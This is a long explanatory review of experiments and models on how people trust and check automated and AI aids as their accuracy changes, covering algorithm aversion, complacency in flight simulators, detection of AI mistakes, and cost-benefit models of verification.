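The best-known account of how people respond to machine errors is by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who used the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Participants in their experiments had a financial incentive to forecast well. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes their main finding that people who had seen the algorithm err were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster. This happened even on a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

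A common explanation is again that people expect algorithms to be perfect. They put a human's error down to circumstances but take an algorithm's error as a sign that it is fundamentally inadequate. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* presents this explanation along with evidence for the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's on various analytical tasks.

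Researchers disagree partly about what counts as algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others include any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. The difference matters because people who reject an algorithm without any sign that it is better are not necessarily making a mistake.

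Learning that an algorithm has made mistakes does not always make people use it less. In the first speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, people followed the model more after learning that it had been wrong on four of 20 dates. Unlike participants in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues, they decided on each prediction separately instead of choosing between forecasters. They also saw only a total score, which may reduce trust less than watching individual mistakes.

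### When an AI steadily improves or declines

Most of these studies keep the AI's accuracy fixed, but Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) changed it gradually over 300 rounds. Their 98 participants played geologists testing soil. In each round, they saw an automated aid's recommendation, then a brief image of blue and orange squares in a 51:49 ratio, and had to say which colour was more common. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points every 50 rounds. For the other, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew that reliability might vary, but received no feedback on their answers or the aid's. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) later extended this experiment.

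Trust fell in both groups. It held up at first and then declined when the aid was getting worse, but it declined steadily when the aid was getting better, even though the improving aid made no mistakes in the last 50 rounds. In Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation*, one of the researchers suggests that people who decide an aid is poor stop checking whether it has improved. But the accuracy of people with the improving aid rose along with the aid's, so they had not stopped using it altogether.

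A second experiment tested whether higher initial reliability would help. Another 49 people used an aid that was 70% reliable at first, reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 rounds and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start using it. The evidence for that threshold is weak because they recruited this group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting levels. The new group also initially trusted its 70% reliable aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% reliable one.

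Holland and colleagues then measured how much people depended on the aid. Participants now gave an answer before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers could calculate the switch fraction. They recruited 139 people but excluded those whose first answers were close to guesswork, which left 80. This time trust stayed roughly level in both groups. The switch fraction rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid improved and fell by about 3 when it got worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

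People may therefore depend more on an improving aid without reporting more trust in it. One reason could be that, without feedback, they can notice the improvement only from how often the aid agrees with them. Someone who is right 75% of the time will agree with an aid that is right 50% of the time in 50% of rounds, and with a perfect aid in 75%.

People could also switch to the aid's answers more often without changing their opinion of it. A person who disagrees with a perfect aid is always wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers, so they give them up more easily. Final accuracy is an even weaker measure of how much people depend on the aid. It would rise with the aid's reliability even if people switched equally often, because they would be switching to better answers.

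In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 participants the correct answer after every round, but trust still did not rise or fall with the aid's reliability. The group that began with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, which suggests that first impressions last. However, the statistical test seems to treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent, so this result is less certain than it appears. The lack of change in trust is surprising because a single feedback screen had a clear effect in the speed-dating experiments, but here participants would have had to keep count themselves of how often the aid was right.

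### Does trust come back?

In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, trust in an automated system fell after faults but recovered soon afterwards. However, earlier research generally finds that people lose trust faster than they gain it, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* reports the same asymmetry in an experiment where people worked with a robot on five batteries in turn. When the robot was always reliable, trust rose significantly between the first battery and the last, but most of the changes from one battery to the next were too small to detect. When the robot was always unreliable, most of the changes from one battery to the next were significant drops. However, trust in the reliable robot was already fairly high after the first battery, so it had less room to rise.

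*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) is the most direct test of recovery. Researchers at Paderborn University made an AI's advice worse and then better again. Each of the 131 participants judged either whether pictures were real or AI-generated, or which of two categories geometric shapes belonged to. They classified 216 images alone and later did so with advice. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images. That chance fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the rest.

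Participants seem to have noticed the decline gradually. Their trust did not clearly change when the advice first dropped to 75% accuracy, but they reported less trust and more distrust after the blocks at 60% and 45%. Both ratings stayed at about those levels while the AI gave good advice again. These ratings are the only evidence that participants noticed the decline, because the researchers did not ask them how accurate they thought the advice was.

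Participants' behaviour recovered even though their trust did not. Their sensitivity (d′) in telling the two kinds of image apart fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 and then returned to 2.0. The advice was equally good in the first and last phases, so equal performance suggests that participants used it about as much as before, and they also reported doing so.

The Paderborn researchers tested whether a warning would protect people from the bad advice. They told half the participants that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The other half also read that errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

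The warning did not help. Advice raised participants' d′ above what they achieved alone by 0.85 among those who received the warning and by 0.89 among those who did not. Participants who read the warning gained slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice harmed them about as much as the others. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the expected benefit. Both groups knew that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compared a stronger warning with a weaker one.

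The researchers compare their instruction to chatbot disclaimers and doubt that a warning before use has much effect. But they cite a 2024 study by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance. That disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, whereas the Paderborn participants read their instruction only at the start.

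## Do people catch fewer mistakes when the AI is more accurate?

People sometimes catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes when the AI is more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. The clearest declines come from simulations in which people have other work to do and the system almost never fails. Some experiments have found no decline, or even an improvement. Even when the share falls, people usually miss fewer mistakes in total, because a more accurate AI makes fewer.

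### The flight-simulator experiments

The question first came up in aviation, where investigators suspected that pilots had stopped watching their automated systems. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people using a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, they had to catch it themselves.

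*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier run of this experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability, the automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) and left two for the participant. At low reliability, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. Reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. All participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

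When the automation's reliability kept changing, people soon caught more than 80% of the failures. People whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, although the two groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group. The 1993 experiment found the same pattern, with a substantial gap between the groups after about 20 minutes.

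These results show that people monitor poorly when reliability never changes, but they are much weaker evidence that people monitor worse when reliability is higher. In the 1992 report, people whose system had a constant reliability of 87.5% did not monitor significantly better or worse than people whose system had a constant reliability of 56.25%. Each of these subgroups probably had only six people, so the experiment could have missed even a large difference.

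Other similar studies do suggest that the level of reliability affects how well people catch failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites one in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots a similar simulation with low, moderate or high reliability, and found the most complacency when reliability was high and constant.

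In the 1993 study, however, when participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

### Systems that almost never fail

An automated monitor that misses one malfunction in eight would be too unreliable for a real cockpit, so later studies made failures much rarer. In a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing this failure than they were at noticing malfunctions when monitoring without automation. More of them caught the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it happened in the last ten.

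*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) compared different levels of reliability in two studies, again using a flight task that participants controlled by hand. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse with experience and was worse on more demanding displays. This is the most direct support in the older research for the idea that people check automation less well when it is more reliable.

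*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on the same subject, also found that people who reported more trust in automation were worse at monitoring overall. This doesn't prove that trust made them careless, because people who miss a system's failures have little reason to distrust it.

When each participant sees only one failure, the detection rate is the share of participants who noticed it, so researchers need many participants to measure the rate precisely.

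### Finding a T among Ls

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy of an AI in a search task done by American online workers. Each image showed ten shapes on a cloudy background, and participants had to say whether one of them was a perfect T. The others were L-like shapes with an off-centre crossbar. Each participant judged 120 images, most of which contained a T.

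In the first experiment, 37 people working without an AI judged 80% of the images correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. In the other four experiments, a simulated AI drew a blue box around any shape it classified as a T. The researchers decided in advance which boxes would be wrong. A real model would have made more mistakes on certain kinds of image, and the difficulty of those images could have distorted the results.

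Two types of mistake matter most here. In a false alarm, the AI boxed an L in an image that had no T, and participants could catch this by looking inside the box. In the other type, the AI left a T unmarked, and participants had to search the whole image to find it. (The AI also sometimes boxed an L when there was a T elsewhere. Anyone who accepted that box would answer "T present" and be right by accident, so those images reveal little about detection.)

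The second experiment split 208 people into six groups, with AI accuracy ranging from 50% to 95% of the images across the groups. When the AI was often wrong, people caught nearly all of its false alarms. They caught a significantly smaller share at 95% accuracy than at 50%, even though checking a box took only a glance.

Unmarked Ts were much harder to catch at every level of accuracy. People found them less often than participants working without AI in the first experiment, who found Ts 74% of the time. The true gap may be wider, because only the second experiment required workers to have a record of high-quality work.

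The table shows the share of the AI's mistakes that participants caught. For experiments 4 and 5, the figures are simple averages across three versions of the instructions.

| Experiment and type of mistake | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: false alarms | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| 2: unmarked Ts | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| 3: false alarms, when the AI made no other mistakes | 78% | 74% | 64% |
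| 3: unmarked Ts, when the AI made no other mistakes | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 3: false alarms, when they were two-thirds of mistakes | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| 3: unmarked Ts, when they were two-thirds of mistakes | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| 4: false alarms | 53% | 40% | 56% |
| 4: unmarked Ts | 36% | 28% | 34% |
| 5: false alarms | 40% | 55% | 54% |
| 5: unmarked Ts | 28% | 32% | 37% |

The third experiment, with 587 people, gave conflicting results. When the AI made only one type of mistake, people seemed to catch fewer of its mistakes as its accuracy rose, but the trend was not statistically significant. When most of the mistakes were unmarked Ts, people caught significantly fewer of them at 90% accuracy than at 70%. When most were false alarms, people caught significantly more of them at 90%.

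The fourth and fifth experiments had about 300 people each. Neither found that accuracy affected how well people detected unmarked Ts. In the fifth, people caught fewer false alarms at 70% accuracy than at 80% or 90%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Matzen and colleagues suggest that the later results differ because those experiments included workers without the quality record. These workers caught fewer mistakes to begin with, so their detection rate had less room to fall. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why detection sometimes rose. Chance probably contributed too, since at 90% accuracy most groups saw only a few mistakes of each type.

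People also differed widely in how many mistakes they caught. In the third experiment, most participants whose AI made only false alarms caught nearly all of them, but some accepted almost every one. Out of roughly 30 people in each group, 5 did so with the 70% accurate AI and 11 with the 90% accurate AI. The average share of false alarms caught therefore fell partly because more people had stopped checking altogether.

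Response times support this reading. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than people who caught one, which suggests that they hadn't looked inside the box. With unmarked Ts, right and wrong answers took about equally long, so people were apparently searching for the T and failing to find it. A low detection rate can therefore reflect mistakes that are hard to see rather than carelessness.

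The last two experiments also varied the instructions. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they were given a general warning to look out for them than when they were asked to judge every image correctly. Detection rose from about 43% to 59% for false alarms and from 26% to 37% for unmarked Ts. Warnings about one type of mistake did not improve detection of that type.

These results come from an abstract task with low stakes. Participants earned a flat $2 however well they did, received no feedback and were told to work quickly. Still, they had no second task to distract them, so the decline in the second experiment shows that people can become complacent even when they have only one task.

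### Recent experiments that vary accuracy

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 also used AIs of different accuracy, but none of them settles the question.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were lies with help from either a good or a poor lie-detection model. AUC measures how well someone separates lies from truths, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The good model had an AUC of 0.90 and its users 0.76. The poor model had 0.54 and its users 0.57, which was not significantly better.

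So on balance, the users of the poor model did not correct many of its mistakes. But people are bad at spotting lies, as the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues illustrated. These users may have been willing to overrule the model but had no better judgement of their own. An AUC also combines the effects of right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from it what share of either model's mistakes people caught.

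*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment in which 36 students sorted shapes into near-circles and ellipses. Each student did one session without an aid, one with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and one with an aid that was right 50% of the time. They answered more slowly when the advice was wrong, which suggests they noticed that it conflicted with what they saw.

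The experiment can show only a limited amount about detection because the researchers excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers judged that these students were not engaged in the task, but complacency would also lead people to accept a good aid's wrong advice. Because the rule was applied only to the better aid, the results make people look more watchful with it than they were.

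A second experiment switched at random between aids of different reliability from one trial to the next. The aid's reliability then mattered less, and whether each piece of advice was right mattered more. Perhaps people need to use one system for a while before its accuracy changes how they treat it.

In the third study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none.

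Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so a correct final answer meant the participant had caught a mistake. Participants caught 58% of these mistakes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Half of the participants had also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. These unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, and whenever the AI performed badly, they were more accurate than the final answers. People therefore do not automatically become good at catching an AI's mistakes when it is very inaccurate.

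The study cannot show whether the detection rate rose or fell with the AI's accuracy. For the first three blocks, Schlicker and colleagues report only how often the final answers were right, which combines cases where people accepted right advice with cases where they rejected wrong advice. The blocks also always came in the same order, and in the last one the sound did not match the picture.

### Studies that only compare right and wrong advice

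Many more studies give everyone the same AI and compare cases where it is right with cases where it is wrong. These studies can show that wrong advice misleads people, often badly, but not that the AI's overall accuracy is the reason, because no one uses a less accurate AI for comparison.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 mammogram study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

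| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten correct suggestions at the start may well have made the radiologists less critical. But the study had no comparison group whose AI made mistakes from the beginning, so the radiologists might have followed a visibly worse AI just as often.

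*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) has a more useful comparison, because some participants looked for defects in video games without an AI. On cases that the AI misjudged, participants who saw its output were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for those who worked alone. This shows that the mistakes were due partly to the AI's wrong judgements, and not only to the difficulty of the cases.

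The AI in that study also described what was on the screen. When both its description and its judgement were wrong, people were right 9.8% of the time with the AI, compared with 30.6% without it. But when its description was right and only its judgement was wrong, people did better with the AI (51.7%) than without it (37.0%). So the number of mistakes people catch depends heavily on what else the AI shows them, even when its overall accuracy stays the same.

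### Fewer mistakes caught, but fewer missed

Suppose that people do catch a smaller share of a better AI's mistakes. Whether more mistakes get past them depends on how many there were to begin with:

missed errors = number of cases × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate)

An AI with 80% accuracy makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them misses 80. An AI with 98% accuracy makes only 20, and a reviewer who catches 25% of them misses 15. The second reviewer catches a much smaller share of the mistakes, but the final work contains less than a fifth as many errors. Even a reviewer who accepted everything from the more accurate AI would miss only 20.

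A more accurate AI leads to more missed mistakes only if the share people catch falls enough to outweigh the reduction in mistakes. For example, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% cuts the number of mistakes in 1,000 answers from 100 to 50. If a reviewer caught 60% of the original 100, 40 got through. For more than 40 of the 50 to get through, the reviewer would have to catch less than 20% of them.

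The break-even point depends on what share of the AI's errors the reviewer caught at the start. The table shows how low that share would have to fall before the reviewer missed more errors with a more accurate AI than with the original 90% accurate one.

| Accuracy rises from 90% to | Reviewer used to catch 60% | Reviewer used to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | below 50% | below 87.5% |
| 95% | below 20% | below 80% |
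| 98% | impossible | below 50% |

When an AI becomes more accurate, careful reviewers are the most likely to end up missing more mistakes than before. If the AI made 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who caught 90% of them missed only ten, and a modest lapse in attention can cancel out a small improvement in the AI. A reviewer who caught less than half missed more than 50, so if the AI's mistakes fall to 50, that reviewer cannot miss more than before, even by overlooking all of them.

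The declines that Matzen and colleagues measured were far short of the break-even point. In their second experiment, people caught about 80% of false alarms and unmarked Ts with the 70% accurate AI and about 70% with the 90% accurate one, but the number they missed fell from 4.8 to 2.4 per 120 images. The detection rate fell more steeply, from 54% to 34%, in the part of the third experiment where most mistakes were unmarked Ts, but the number of missed mistakes still fell from about 17 to about eight.

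The same reasoning applies to the flight simulator, where the less reliable automation left seven failures per block for participants to catch and the more reliable automation left two. A participant who caught 60% of the seven would miss an average of 2.8 per block, which is more than the two they would miss if they caught none of the failures left by the more reliable automation.

### When a lower detection rate still matters

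The number of missed mistakes doesn't show how serious they are. For example, an AI might draft 1,000 prescriptions and make 100 mistakes, five of which could kill a patient. A new version might make only 50 mistakes, including the same five. If the pharmacist goes from catching 60% of every kind of mistake to catching 30%, the average number missed falls from 40 to 35, but the average number of potentially fatal mistakes missed rises from 2 to 3.5.

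If the new version also made half as many dangerous mistakes, the pharmacist would miss 1.75 of them on average, slightly fewer than before. Anyone replacing an AI with a more accurate one therefore needs to know which mistakes the improvement removed, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

It also matters whether anything else would catch the mistake. Pharmacy software can reject a dose above the permitted maximum even if the pharmacist is not paying attention, but it may not catch a normal dose that is unsafe because of something the patient mentioned at the counter. If a better AI mainly avoids mistakes the software would have stopped anyway, the final prescriptions hardly improve, and they can get worse if the pharmacist becomes less attentive.

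Finally, an AI can become less accurate. Suppose a fault or a change in the incoming cases lowers the 98% accurate AI's accuracy to 80%. If its reviewer keeps the same habits and still catches 25% of mistakes, 150 of the 200 mistakes in the next 1,000 cases will get through. That is nearly twice the 80 missed by the reviewer who was used to an 80% accurate AI and caught 60% of its mistakes.

Reviewers may not notice such a fault and start checking more carefully. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI went from 90% accuracy to getting everything wrong within 40 recordings, but only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

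## Why would people check a better AI less?

Checking a more accurate AI finds fewer mistakes, so it is less worth the time. Rare mistakes are also harder to recognise, because reviewers who seldom see one need stronger evidence before objecting. People with other work may also give that work the attention the AI no longer seems to need. Some of this drop in checking is sensible.

### What a check is worth

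Checking an output pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose an analyst named Priya reviews reports drafted by an AI. A check takes her one minute and catches half of the errors, and each error she misses adds 30 minutes of work later. If the AI is 80% accurate, a check saves her 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 minutes on average. At 95% accuracy, it saves only 45 seconds, less than the minute it takes. Above about 93% accuracy, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

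Priya could also vary how long she checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best checking time, assuming that the chance of an error staying hidden shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours. The best checking time in minutes is then

5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

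The 0.85% is the five minutes of searching divided by the 590 minutes that finding an error saves. If the AI's error rate is below that, the best checking time is zero.

| AI accuracy | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 98% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
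| 99.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

The detection rate falls sharply even though this reviewer does everything right. Until the AI is more than 99% accurate, improving it saves time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. The number of missed errors stays constant because of the exponential assumption. With other detection curves, Lijo finds that it drifts as the AI improves.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate. In the same example, a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven. Good evidence about the rate is slow to collect. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, which checked more when told the error rate was higher but tended to check either everything or nothing.

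Missed errors often harm an employer more than the reviewer. If Priya herself loses only ten of the 30 minutes when she misses an error, checking is no longer worth her time once the AI is more than 80% accurate, although her employer would want her to continue up to 93%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict in general. In its model, even workers who understand the AI perfectly and act rationally can check less than their employer would want. A small difference in how well two workers detect errors can also lead one to verify the AI's work and the other to accept it unchecked. This might partly explain why, in the letter-search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, some people caught nearly all of the AI's false alarms and others almost none.

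As an AI improves, paying people for correct results does less to encourage checking. If the AI is 90% accurate, Priya's one-minute check is worthwhile only when a missed error would lose her at least 20 minutes. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 200 minutes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that payment schemes based on accuracy similarly stop motivating human effort as the AI gets better. Bastani and Cachon find that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay when the AI is more accurate, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output.

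People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in roughly this way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, users of AI agents said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One recalled that seeing an AI cite a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". But money is clearly not the only reason people check, since many of Matzen and colleagues' participants checked carefully even though they were paid a flat fee.

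### When mistakes are rare

In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss it more often when few of the images contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) traces its study in visual cognition to work by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, and reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection fell roughly with the logarithm of how often a target appeared, and was extremely poor for the rarest targets.

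Raising an AI's accuracy from 80% to 98% makes its mistakes ten times rarer. According to signal detection theory, someone reviewing its work might then catch a smaller share of those mistakes, even without any lapse of attention.

Suppose that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Correct outputs average 0 on a scale of suspicion and wrong ones average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5. A reviewer who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should object only when an output is more likely to be wrong than right. That happens above a threshold of

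d′/2 + ln(accuracy ÷ error rate) / d′

With an 80% accurate AI, the threshold is 0.75 + ln(4)/1.5 = 1.67, and 43% of wrong outputs look suspicious enough to reach it. With a 98% accurate AI, the threshold rises to 3.34, and only 3% of wrong outputs reach it. The reviewer examines each output just as well as before, but most of the suspicious-looking outputs are correct with the more accurate AI.

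This calculation treats a missed error and a needless objection as equally bad. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the reviewer should multiply the error rate in the formula by ten, which lowers the threshold.

| AI accuracy | Errors caught, equal costs | Correct outputs rejected, equal costs | Errors caught, misses 10 times as bad | Correct outputs rejected, misses 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
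| 80% | 43% | 5% | 91% | 44% |
| 90% | 24% | 1% | 79% | 25% |
| 95% | 11% | 0.3% | 63% | 12% |
| 98% | 3% | 0.04% | 38% | 4% |

The detection rate of the reviewer who minds misses more still falls as the AI improves, but from a much higher level. This reviewer also rejects more correct outputs. In 1,000 outputs from the 98% accurate AI, they would catch seven or eight of the 20 errors and reject about 35 correct outputs. To keep catching 43% of errors at 98% accuracy, a reviewer would have to consider missing an error about 12 times as bad as rejecting a correct output.

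People respond to such incentives, though apparently not enough to cancel the effect of rarity. In the 2023 study *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When the rarer targets carried higher rewards, rarity still influenced search more than reward did.

A higher threshold for objecting should reduce both detections and needless objections. Cox (2026) reports in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that both typically fall when the thing people are looking for is rare. People also stop looking sooner when they haven't found anything, so real reviewers probably look less carefully than the one in the calculation.

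Boredom may matter even more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in either 10% or 50% of the searches. After one in four searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how rare the targets were did little to improve predictions of misses once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering.

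Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has a direct effect, and they don't claim that mind wandering explains everything. They did not control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. False alarms offer one way to separate the explanations, because they became more common in this study when people's minds wandered, whereas a higher threshold would make them less common.

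### Attention goes to other work

Most people who supervise an AI also have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Operators can do their other tasks better if they watch the automation less, and when the automation is reliable, it seems like the safest task to neglect.

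The formula for the value of checking can include what Priya would otherwise do with the minute a check takes. With a 90% accurate AI, the check saves her 1.5 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if she would otherwise be idle. If she could save two minutes by answering a client's question instead, she should leave the report unchecked. Real operators don't have to reason like this, since they may just look at the gauge less often when they have more to do elsewhere.

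This explanation fits the flight-simulator experiments, where reliability made no difference to people who had only the gauges to watch. But it can't account for the decline that Matzen and colleagues found in an experiment where people had only one task.

### A model in which a better AI leads to worse decisions

Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a simple model to show that reduced effort can outweigh an AI's improvement. A recruiter has to decide whether to interview a candidate, who is either good or bad. The AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The density of the scores, which describes how often each score occurs, is

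a × s^(a−1) for good candidates

a × (1 − s)^(a−1) for bad candidates

where a is the AI's precision. If a is 1, every score is equally common among good and bad candidates, so the AI is useless. As a rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

If p is the share of candidates who are good, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability that a candidate with score s is good:

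p × s^(a−1) / [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can go with the more likely answer or study the candidate, which takes effort C but always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1, so studying is worth the effort if the chance of being wrong without it is greater than C. The recruiter therefore studies candidates whose posterior lies between C and 1 − C and follows the AI on the rest.

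Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. If a is 2, the AI alone is 75% accurate and the posterior happens to equal the score. The recruiter therefore studies everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8. But 4% of good candidates score below 0.2 and 4% of bad ones score above 0.8, and the recruiter gets all of these wrong. The same calculation for other values of a gives:

| Precision (a) | AI's own accuracy | Candidates studied | Joint accuracy | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
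|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, joint accuracy falls from 100% to a low of about 95.6%, when the AI is roughly 80% accurate, and then climbs back towards 100%. The recruiter's payoff, which is joint accuracy minus a penalty for effort, rises throughout. So a recruiter can gain from a better AI while making more mistakes, because the effort saved is worth more to the recruiter than the accuracy lost. The employer may not think the trade is worthwhile, because it has to live with the mistakes.

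The left side of the U comes from the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, which is why the recruiter with a useless AI makes perfect decisions. The same assumption leads to Dell'Acqua's second theorem, that people who underestimate an AI make better decisions, since extra effort can only help.

Dell'Acqua acknowledges that if effort led to the right answer less reliably, the curve would be J-shaped, ending higher than it began. Suppose a recruiter who studies a candidate ignores the AI and is right 90% of the time. The four AIs in the table then give joint accuracies of 90%, 87%, 92% and 98%. If the recruiter is right only 72% of the time, the dip disappears, and joint accuracy rises from 72% to 76%, 88% and 97%. So in the model, a better AI lowers joint accuracy mainly when people are very good at the task and merely reluctant to make the effort.

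### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online freelance platform at their usual hourly rates. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua told them to consider only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew which decisions were right.

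Each recruiter got, at random, a perfect AI, one that was 85% accurate, one that was 75% accurate, or no AI. Those with an AI read how accurate it was. The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, if they had one, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which they got no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures in the table are adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

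| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

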